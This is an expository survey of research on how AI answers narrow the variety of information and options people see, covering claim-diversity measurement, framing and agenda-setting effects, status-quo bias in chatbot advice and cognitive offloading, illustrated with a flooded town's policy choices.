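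Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores look more alarming than they should. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Comparing them with answers to unrelated questions, which score about 0.11, therefore makes a score of 0.8 look too much like near-duplication. Using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8.

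Part of the effect remained under the stricter comparison, because the original same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Neither team knows how varied people's answers to the same questions would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so may just be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

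*Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) argues that differences between models may be hardest to see when each gives a single answer, and uses ranked lists to look for them. Two models that both put the wall first might differ on everything below it. Their agreement on the wall could also be justified if each had good grounds for it.

### Counting claims by meaning

Embeddings are a crude way to measure differences in information. A sentence that calls the mathematician Claude Shannon the father of information theory and one that denies it have an embedding similarity of 0.94. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) use this example in *What and Whose Knowledge?* to explain why they count claims instead. In the August 2026 revision, they measure *epistemic diversity*, the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers.

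They began with prompt templates such as "write me an essay about" a topic, removed those that didn't seek information, and drew 200 at random. Every model received all 200 for every topic. Another language model then went through each answer three sentences at a time and split it into separate claims.

A program then grouped claims that meant the same thing, putting two together if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "In 1989, the Berlin Wall came down" would go in one group. "The Berlin Wall fell in the 1980s" would not join them, because it follows from the other two but doesn't imply them.

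When Wright and colleagues had a language model check samples of this sorting, the groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for consistency, but about 14% of the claims left on their own should have been in a group. Missed matches make a source look more varied than it is. The same program processed the models' answers and the web pages, but its error rate may have differed between them.

The number of groups alone would be a poor measure, because a claim that appears once in ten thousand answers would count as much as one that appears in nearly all of them. Wright and colleagues therefore use *Hill-Shannon diversity*, which ecologists developed for counting species. It is the exponential of the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread:

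diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of all claims that fall in one group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all groups. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes the result as the effective number of distinct, equally common elements.

Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about the flooded town: a wall would protect the centre, dredging would lower the water, upstream storage would delay it, and moving the riskiest houses would reduce the damage. If it makes each claim equally often, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its exponential is 4. If the claim about the wall makes up 70% of all the claims and the others 10% each, that claim contributes 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others 0.23. The total is 0.94, and its exponential is about 2.6. The chatbot still makes four claims, but its answers are only as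 varied as if it made 2.6 claims equally often.

A score twice as high means twice the effective number of claims. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same formula on 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. That number fell to 1.9 when they left out answers that offered several metaphors.

### Making the samples comparable

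A fair comparison also has to account for claims that haven't turned up yet. A sample of 1,000 claims may include most of the distinct claims a repetitive source would make, but only a small share of those a varied source would make. Comparing equal numbers of claims would then understate how much more varied the second source is.

Wright and colleagues estimate each sample's *coverage*, roughly the share of a source's usual output that the sample already represents. The estimate relies on rare claims:

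coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ the number of groups that contain one claim, and f₂ the number that contain two. With 100 claims, 20 of them one of a kind and 10 groups of two, coverage is about 80%. In other words, roughly one in five further claims would be new. Wright and colleagues then cut samples down at random until they had the same coverage as the least complete one.

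### What the count found

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, the newest from August 2025. The 155 topics ranged from democracy and nuclear weapons to K-pop and the Falklands War, and most concerned people or events from 12 countries. The models wrote 1.7 million answers containing about 70 million claims.

Newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, except in the Qwen family. GPT-5 produced more than five times as many effective claims as GPT-4o, its predecessor in the study. This goes against the view that the variety of model output is flat or falling. But most of the improvement disappeared when Wright and colleagues scored the same answers with embeddings, as Jiang and colleagues had done.

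Retrieval raised the average number of effective claims per topic from about 940, when models answered from training alone, to about 1,600, when they were given passages from the top 20 search results. Part of that gain may depend on the set-up, because the researchers matched passages to each prompt and shuffled the relevant ones. A product that gave every user the same three passages might gain less.

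Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. After allowing for retrieval and differences between model versions, small models scored about 220 more effective claims than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat it more closely. They didn't check whether small models' extra claims were true, and small models may make more mistakes. GPT-5, whose size OpenAI doesn't disclose, gave the most varied answers of any model.

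The answers also leaned towards English-language accounts. Wright and colleagues took claims that models had made without retrieval about topics from eight countries, and matched them to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five countries, the models' claims that matched the English articles were significantly more varied than those that matched the local ones. The reverse was not true in any country. The prompts were all in English, so the test doesn't show what someone asking in Korean or Portuguese would get.

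Retrieval didn't remove this unevenness. It increased the variety of answers most for countries whose topics had the most varied search results, and the searches were run from the United States. If a foreign town's flood plans exist only in the local language, an English search may not find them.

### Comparing chatbots with a web search

No model's answers were as varied as Google search results. As a baseline, Wright and colleagues searched Google for each topic and collected up to 40 pages. The search results averaged 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model.

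The University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly describes GPT-5's information as at least 18.7% less varied than Google's. The difference of 489 claims is 18.7% of GPT-5's total but 15.7% of Google's, so GPT-5's information is about 15.7% less varied. Both percentages describe only the best model. Models without retrieval averaged about 70% below the search baseline.

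The true gap is probably wider than the measured one. The web pages had lower coverage than the models' answers, so more of the web pages' claims had yet to be found. Wright and colleagues also used only one search term per topic, while people use many and find different pages.

But hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about democracy or asks a chatbot about it in 200 different ways. The study is evidence about the diversity of what many people could see between them. It doesn't show that one person learns less from a chatbot. Someone who opens the top two search results might find two encyclopedia articles that say much the same thing, and a single chatbot answer might cover more. To find out, researchers would have to compare one answer with the few pages a person opens.

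More variety isn't always better. A false claim that nobody else makes raises the score as much as a true one, and 40 web pages may contain many of both. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only valid answers. If there are 30 sound ways to deal with the floods and a chatbot mentions six, its coverage is 20%. Like any score based on a reference list, this figure depends on who drew up the list.

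Counting claims can also fail to reveal a narrow perspective, as counting topics did with the book reviews. A chatbot could make hundreds of distinct claims about a wall's height, materials and foundations, and score well without mentioning who would have to move.

### Newer models

Companies have released newer models since GPT-5, and the later evidence is mixed. The 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested were about as repetitive as those in *Artificial Hivemind*. The average similarity between one model's metaphors on a topic was 0.805. Writing a metaphor is a different task from explaining a subject, so this result doesn't contradict the rise that Wright and colleagues found.

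*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tracked five families of openly available models from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of difference. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that changed significantly. When compared using embeddings, however, different models appeared 10% closer.

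Some of the growing differences between models were in style. The largest reported increase, 169%, was in how answers end, which doesn't matter to a resident choosing between a wall and a storage scheme. If the differences extend to content, she would learn more by asking a second company's model than by asking the first one again.

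## How the written answer frames the problem

An answer can mention every option, contain no false statement and still favour one of them. Suppose the flooded town's council asks for a short briefing on what it could do. One version might read:

> *Engineering solutions.* A flood wall would protect 400 homes in the town centre. It is the best-established option, and builders could finish it in two years on land the council already owns. Dredging would let the river carry more water. *Other measures.* Some residents have also suggested storing water on farmland upstream, fitting flood doors to houses, or moving families out of the lowest streets.

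Another might read:

> Some options keep people out of the water's way. Buying the 40 lowest houses at full market price would end flood damage there for good, and flood doors would reduce the damage in the next few streets. Other options keep the water out of the town. Storing water on farmland upstream would lower the river's peak before it arrives. A wall would protect 400 homes but cut the centre off from the river, and the council would have to repeat any dredging every few years.

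Both briefings list the same five options, and every statement in them could be true. But the first will probably leave a councillor thinking about the wall, and the second will probably leave them thinking about the houses. In psychology, a *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by the wording, order or grouping of the same information. The briefings differ in all three, and they also leave out different facts.

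### What a summary leaves out

The first briefing omits that the council would pay the owners of the lowest houses, so the purchase sounds like an eviction. The second omits how quickly builders could finish the wall. A summary this short has to leave out nearly everything, and it distorts the choice when the missing facts mostly favour one side.

Omission also affects which issues people think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the answers with how much coverage newspapers, magazines and television news gave each issue. The correlation was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. Researchers use the term *agenda-setting* for the media's influence on which issues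 seem important, whatever side people take on them. But a correlation can't show which came first, and journalists may have covered the issues that voters already cared about.

Language models could have a similar influence if they keep bringing up the same solutions. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) measured which solutions to climate change models suggest more or less often after companies turn them from text predictors into assistants. The researchers gave the text predictor and the assistant from each of eight openly available model families the same 64 requests, 50 times each. Most requests were variations on "in a sentence, describe the best concrete solution". A program picked out the key terms in the answers and sorted them into 48 topics.

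Renewable energy gained the most. The odds that a large assistant mentioned it were about 45 times the odds for the smaller text predictors. The paper describes this as 45 times more likely, but a ratio of odds is different from a ratio of probabilities. For example, if a text predictor mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or about 83% of answers, which is roughly eight times as often.

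Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common. Nuclear energy and carbon pricing appeared more often in answers from four newer models, including small versions of Claude and GPT-5, than in those from the older assistants, while social and economic change appeared even less often. Peter and colleagues conclude that the models favour technical fixes over political change.

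Their second test, on poverty and homelessness, fits that reading less well. Training the models as assistants multiplied the odds of mentioning retraining for workers by about 11 and a universal basic income by about 27. It cut the odds of mentioning landlord reform by a factor of about 22 and pension reform by a factor of about 27. Universal basic income gained more than retraining did, even though it would be a very large political change.

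The wording of the requests may explain some of the shift. A plain text predictor often follows instructions loosely, but an assistant trained to follow them will stick to "concrete" and "in a sentence" and so will be less likely to propose transforming society. When the researchers had the newer models brainstorm before answering, some of the neglected topics reappeared, though they remained rare.

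The text predictors are also only a point of comparison, and how often they mention a topic doesn't show how often it should be mentioned. Renewable energy may belong in nearly every one-sentence answer about climate change. A longer report has room for more solutions, and one that draws on retrieved documents may give them different prominence. The study didn't test whether the models' emphasis changes what readers consider important.

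### Sorting views into sides

Many summaries of a dispute consist of a case for and a case against. If the council asks whether it should build the wall, such a summary will probably list upstream storage as a reason not to build it. The reader then learns that storage might make the wall unnecessary but may never learn what storage costs or which farms would flood. The summary also has no place for the view of a tenant who would accept either plan if somebody paid her moving costs.

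This arrangement can hide an answer's narrowness from auditors as well as readers. The DeepTRACE audit accepted any answer with at least one statement for and one against, so a report could pass without mentioning any alternative to the wall.

Headings can change how much weight a reader gives an option, even when the text under them stays the same. Suppose a councillor divides her attention equally between the two headings in the first briefing, and then equally between the options under each. The wall gets a quarter of her attention and upstream storage gets a sixth. If storage had its own heading, it would get a third. The heading "Other measures" also suggests that the options under it matter less.

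### What comes first

Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the list of results. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a summary changes people's views when the results below it stay the same. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 adults in the United States and showed each a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

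Every page showed the same 12 results for its topic, in random order. Four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. The 396 people in the control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. It therefore added no information, and readers could see the opposing case on the same page.

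Even so, people's views moved towards the summary. The table shows how far they moved compared with the control group, in standard deviations.

| What people reported | After a summary of benefits | After a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

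The two groups ended up about 0.8 points apart on the six-point attitude scale. People spent about as long on the page with or without a summary, so extra reading time doesn't explain the result.

Most of the shift in attitudes occurred even when the summary came halfway down the page, although Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied too heavily on what they read first. A summary of harms changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more at the top than in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference was smaller and not significant. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

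Summaries of benefits had the most influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who generally trusted AI. Summaries of harms also had a stronger effect on intentions and policy views among people who trusted AI, but familiarity with the topic made no significant difference to how much these summaries changed attitudes. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page could have affected those ratings.

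The researchers asked for one-sided summaries, so the experiment measures the effect a slanted summary can have, but not how slanted ordinary summaries are. Participants also couldn't click on the results, and half finished the whole study in under five minutes, whereas someone choosing a treatment for a sick child would presumably read further.

### How much space each view gets

Most of the first briefing is about the wall, and buying the lowest houses gets a single phrase. That imbalance can distort the choice, but so can giving every view the same space. *False balance* means presenting views as evenly matched when the evidence for them is not. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided between the view that people were contributing to the warming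 and the view that natural variation alone could explain it, but about 53% of the articles in their sample gave the two views roughly equal attention.

The results page in Xu and colleagues' experiment has the same feature. It showed four results in favour of raw milk and four against, so a reader could easily conclude that experts are split, although US health agencies advise people not to drink it. The equal numbers let the researchers isolate the effect of the summary, but they also make the control group's attitudes a poor standard for a well-informed view. A summary of the harms of raw milk may have moved people closer to the evidence, in which case the shift was a framing effect but not a distortion.

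An answer can avoid both faults by describing the strength of the support for each view. If nine studies of the river found that dredging would do nothing and one found that it would help, giving each view a paragraph of equal length would mislead the council, and so would leaving out the one study that disagreed. A sentence giving the count would be enough. Giving each view roughly equal space is easier to defend when the disagreement is about values, because counting studies can't settle it.

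### How the wording changes the choice

The best-known framing experiment concerns an imaginary disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked one group of 152 people to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people, and the other would have a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the group (72%) preferred the certain outcome.

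A second group, of 155 people, saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. With one programme 400 people would die, and with the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, although it was the same as the first group's.

Each description of the certain programme omits part of the outcome. "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, and some readers may assume that a few of them will survive too. This omission may explain part of the effect. Similarly, if the centre has 600 homes, someone writing a briefing could describe the wall as protecting 400 of them or as leaving 200 to flood, but a careful writer would give both numbers.

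Emphasis can affect opinions even when nobody intends to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people in the United States read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968 for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, or to present the events in a liberal or a conservative way.

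Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, 3.57 for readers of the default AI summary, 3.67 for the liberal one and 3.36 for the conservative one. All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant but small, at 0.14, 0.28 and 0.13 standard deviations. The liberal summary moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts, while the conservative one had a clear effect only on conservatives.

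The default summary matters most because it is closest to what an ordinary user would get, but its effect within each political group was too small to detect. The result also comes from one older model. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal summaries of many similar events, but they measured readers' opinions on only two.

### Whether an option already exists

Advice can also depend on whether the question presents a policy as new or as already in place. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo wrote 24 policy dilemmas that set emissions cuts against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each policy once as a new initiative and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers.

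The chatbots recommended a plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against the pause. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the preference for existing policy appeared whether that policy helped or harmed the climate.

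A habit of answering "no" would produce the same pair of answers about the turbines. Language models seem to have this habit. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models leaned towards "no" even when the researchers reworded a dilemma so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before.

That habit can't explain a result in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), because the task didn't involve answering yes or no. Five language models chose from a list of ways to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and they favoured whichever division the researchers had described as the current one. So the preference for existing arrangements is probably real, although some of the gap between 70% and 34% may come from the wording of the questions.

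People also prefer the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large representative sample judged a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants rated it lower when told it was planned than when told it already existed. Models that learn from human writing might pick up this preference, and a human adviser might not do better.

Some preference for existing policies is also sensible, because changes cost money and can go wrong. A chatbot that advised one town against building a storage scheme and another against scrapping one could be right both times, since each town would avoid the expense and risk of a change. The advice would be distorted only if it gave these more weight than they deserve. But a councillor who asks only once may not realise that a colleague could get the opposite advice about the same scheme by describing it differently.

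### When the AI helps people write

A councillor might also use an AI system to write her own statement about the floods, and its framing then carries over into what she writes as well as what she reads. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, according to 500 independent judges, and shifted the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

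In two later experiments with 2,582 people in total, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) offered participants biased suggestions for completing their sentences as they wrote (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). The subjects included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). People's attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. The journal *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026.

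Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their opinions. Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people who accept a suggestion have in effect written the view themselves, which can make it feel like their own. The bias was deliberate, as in Xu and colleagues' study, so these results don't show how much an ordinary writing assistant changes people's opinions.

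### Whether any answer could be neutral

Every written answer has to put something first. Editors choose headlines, teachers decide which causes of a war to teach, and an engineer's briefing on floods will probably discuss a wall first. One can therefore reasonably object that AI systems only do what every writer does, and that nobody could define a neutral answer to compare them with. For example, Shu and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia's summaries shows that the two sources affect readers differently, but not which one describes the events more fairly, because Wikipedia's summaries have an emphasis of their own.

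Some frames fit the evidence better than others, though the objection is right that no frame is neutral. A briefing that treats two equally well-supported options very differently is misleading, even if there are several fair ways to arrange it. One test is whether a reader who saw the other arrangement would feel that the first had hidden something important. The owners of the 40 lowest houses would want the council to know about the market price.

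An AI system can also reach many more people than an editor. A shift of 0.1 on a five-point scale, like the one from the default history summaries, is too small for a reader to notice. When people read many different newspapers and books, small leanings in different directions partly cancel out. But if millions of people read summaries by the same model, its leaning pushes them all the same way.

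National broadcasters and standard textbooks have also given millions of people a single account, so reach alone doesn't make AI a new problem. A model doesn't give everyone the same frame either, since its advice can reverse when the question describes a plan as existing instead of new. And a user can get the same briefing under different headings in seconds, which no newspaper offers.

But to do that, the user has to suspect that the headings matter. A newspaper reader usually knows that other papers exist and roughly how they differ, whereas a councillor with one AI briefing has nothing to compare it with. The summary itself may contain little to make her suspicious. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people trusted summaries of only the benefits about as much as summaries of only the harms.

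## Which options a person considers after reading an AI answer

A councillor can read a briefing that covers all five flood options and still consider only two of them before she votes. She might skim the last paragraph, or quickly rule out flood doors because the wall already seems to be the plan.

### Two stages of a choice

Marketing researchers often treat a purchase as a choice in two stages. A shopper who faces forty kinds of toothpaste cuts them down to three or four without much thought, then compares only those. A resident choosing a flood policy does something similar. The chance that she picks an option is the chance that she considers it, multiplied by the chance that she picks it once she has considered it:

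P(chosen) = P(considered) × P(chosen once considered)

Suppose half the residents consider storing water upstream, and 40% of those prefer it to everything else they considered. Then 20% of residents (0.5 × 0.4) choose storage. Suppose residents then start reading AI answers that mention storage only in passing, and the share who consider it drops to 10%. If 40% of that smaller group still prefer it, 4% of residents choose storage, a fall of four-fifths even though nobody's preferences have changed.

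The council would have trouble spotting this from a poll, because a widely considered but unpopular option can get the same 4%.

| | Residents who consider storage | Of those, the share who choose it | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI answers | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| The answers barely mention storage | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| The answers discuss storage but put people off it | 80% | 5% | 4% |

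Most residents in the second row have never thought about storage, while most in the third have thought about it and don't want it. The council can't distinguish these cases with a poll that asks only for people's favourite option, so it would also have to ask which options they had considered.

The 40% probably wouldn't stay fixed in a real town. People who come across storage by themselves are likely to be keener on it than their neighbours, so if everyone learned about it from an AI answer, fewer than 40% would choose it. The share also depends on the other options people are considering. For example, 40% might choose storage over a wall, but only 25% might choose it if they were also thinking about buying out the lowest houses.

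### Anchoring on the first proposal

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though everyone had watched the number come from a wheel. *Anchoring* is the tendency to start from an initial figure and adjust too little.

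The first proposal in an AI answer could have a similar effect. If a briefing opens with a two-metre wall, a resident may ask whether a metre and a half would do, or whether the wall could have a footpath on top. Both questions adjust the first proposal, and neither leads her to consider moving the houses. But the original finding was about numbers, and it may not extend to choices between plans. An AI answer also includes reasons for its first proposal, unlike a number from a wheel.

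*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI system presents just one option. Each of the 192 participants, who were aged 18 to 28 and in the United States, named a decision they were unsure about and two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Some then talked for at least seven minutes to an AI-generated version of themselves, 30 years older, who had taken one of the two paths. It had an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. The control group thought the decision over in their usual way.

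Of those who met only the older self from their first option, 18.4% moved to that option, compared with 8.1% of the control group. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. The paper's abstract calls these shifts significant, but neither reached the usual 5% threshold, and each group had fewer than 40 people. Talking to both older selves had a clearer effect, as 34.2% changed their choice, compared with 10.8% of the control group. Participants decided which self to meet first, so the experiment can't show whether the first conversation had more influence.

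### Fixation on examples

An example can also limit the ideas people come up with themselves. In experiments published in 1991, Jansson and Smith asked engineers and engineering students to design everyday objects, such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a sample design first. Those who saw the sample reused more of its features, including flawed ones and ones the instructions had ruled out. Psychologists call this *design fixation*.

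In 2024, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI. They gave 60 people a visual design task with an example to start from, and let some of them use an AI image generator. Those who used the generator stuck more closely to the example and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who worked without it. How much the tool helped seemed to depend on how people wrote their prompts and used the images. Someone who describes the example in a prompt will get more pictures like it.

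Both studies are about drawing, and a written list of flood options is a different kind of prompt. A list might even weaken fixation, because five different examples are harder to copy than one. But if all five are things to build, a resident who tries to add a sixth will probably think of something else to build.

### When a list looks complete

People often stop looking once they have found something good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. It saves a lot of effort, but it causes problems when someone decides a search is finished because the results look tidy.

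In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for faults in the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, and a last one for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with three branches removed. They should have put about 47% in the last branch to account for the missing causes, but they put 14%. Experienced car mechanics were not much better at noticing the gaps.

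A resident who reads five flood options under neat headings is in much the same position, without even a branch marked "other" to remind her that the list might have gaps. She can ask the AI what is missing, which she couldn't do with a printed diagram, but the list gives her little reason to think of asking.

Adding source links to an AI answer doesn't seem to make people search further. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), by the marketing researcher Shiri Melumad, describes a test in which she and a colleague gave people a version of ChatGPT that put live web links beside its summary. Once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to explore the original pages.

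Some people may have the opposite problem. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes users who keep asking AI systems for one more explanation or comparison and never decide. Adhikari bases the idea on his own experience of writing a thesis and offers no data. Even if the habit is common, it may not necessarily lead people to consider more options, because all their questions can be about the same one.

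### Leaving the thinking to the system

A person who reads ten web pages about floods has to decide which points matter and how they fit together. If they read an AI summary instead, the AI has already done that work. This is an example of *cognitive offloading*, which means using a tool to reduce mental effort, as people do with shopping lists and calculators. The worry is that without that effort, people may not consider the options.

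*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They read up on it with either ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked, then wrote the advice. According to *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), the people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it, and the advice was shorter and less original.

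Melumad and Yun ruled out the possibility that ChatGPT users had shallower knowledge only because ChatGPT gave them less information. In one experiment, 1,979 people each typed one query and then saw the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another, everyone used Google, but one group read ordinary results and the other read Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above them. In both experiments, the people who read a summary ended up with shallower knowledge. Separate readers, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found the advice from AI users less informative and were less likely to follow it.

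The experiment with identical facts is the most relevant to the flooded town. It suggests that two residents can receive the same information but arrive at the town hall having learned different amounts from it, depending on whether they had to piece it together themselves.

Melumad and Yun, however, measured what people learned and wrote, not which options they considered. Shorter advice might leave out some options or just describe them in fewer words. Hedrih also points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Someone whose own house floods has more reason to read past the summary, but the same pattern appeared in later experiments in the series, which used topics that mattered personally to participants.

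*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) compared students who gathered information with a language model to students who used a search engine. The language model reduced students' mental effort, but also the depth of their inquiry.

Research on education as a whole is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* summarises four large reviews from 2025, all of which linked the use of language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. One found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. These results don't necessarily conflict with Melumad and Yun's, because someone else decides what a student with a syllabus and an exam must cover, while a resident reading about floods has to decide that for herself.

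People can also leave the whole choice to an AI system, including which options to consider. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses in their search results, and they tended to accept early proposals. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Models released since then may do better.

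### The illusion of exploratory breadth

A councillor who has weighed two options may believe that she has considered everything. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe a similar belief among scientists, which they call the *illusion of exploratory breadth*. Researchers under this illusion think they are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only the ones that AI tools are good at testing. More generally, a person under this illusion believes they have examined every possibility when they have examined only those the tool offers.

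Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, argue that scientists trust AI tools because they have too much to read and too little time, and the tools seem more objective and thorough than a tired human reader. The tools also make some research easier, especially research that quantifies its subject and predicts outcomes, so scientists do more of it. Questions that depend on context or are hard to quantify get less attention. The tools produce so many new findings that it is hard to notice that the range of questions has shrunk.

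They give a precedent from outside AI. When online studies became popular in the social sciences, researchers came to rely more on asking people about themselves and less on observing their behavior, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

Messeri and Crockett present this as an argument about what may happen. They cite several studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew, and another in which students who answered test questions with AI help did the same. But those studies concern how well people think they understand something, and a resident could overestimate how well she understands flood walls while still knowing that other plans exist.

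The study of car faults comes closer, because it tested whether people notice that possibilities are missing, and mostly they didn't. It also involved no AI. So any list that looks finished may create the illusion, including one from an engineer or a textbook. If so, AI matters mainly because it produces so many such lists.

Melumad and Yun's results fit the argument less well. If AI answers made people overrate what they had learned, the participants who read AI summaries should have felt well informed, but they said they had learned less than the others did. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study that suggests the opposite, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement with their work but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. A person could also feel she had learned little about vegetable gardens yet assume the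 summary had covered the subject.

Researchers could test the illusion by showing participants the same list of flood options, with known gaps. They would tell half the participants that an AI system had compiled it from 300 sources and the other half that a neighbour had written it, then ask everyone to guess how many options were missing. If people who thought the list came from an AI guessed fewer, that would be evidence that the illusion is stronger with AI.

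### When an AI answer adds options

AI can also lead people to consider an option they would have missed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had another group of 40 people each talk to three older selves. Two had taken the paths the participant had named, and the third had taken a path the AI system suggested after reading about the participant's goals. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering who had mentioned a love of teaching might meet an older self who was a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 (20.0%) then chose the new option. In the control group, one person in 37 (2.7%) chose something other than their two original options.

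Everyone in that group had to talk to the third self, so practically all of them considered the new option. In the two-stage formula, the 20% is therefore roughly the share of people who choose the option once they have considered it. In an ordinary answer, the same suggestion might be one line that half the readers skip, and then about 10% of readers would choose it.

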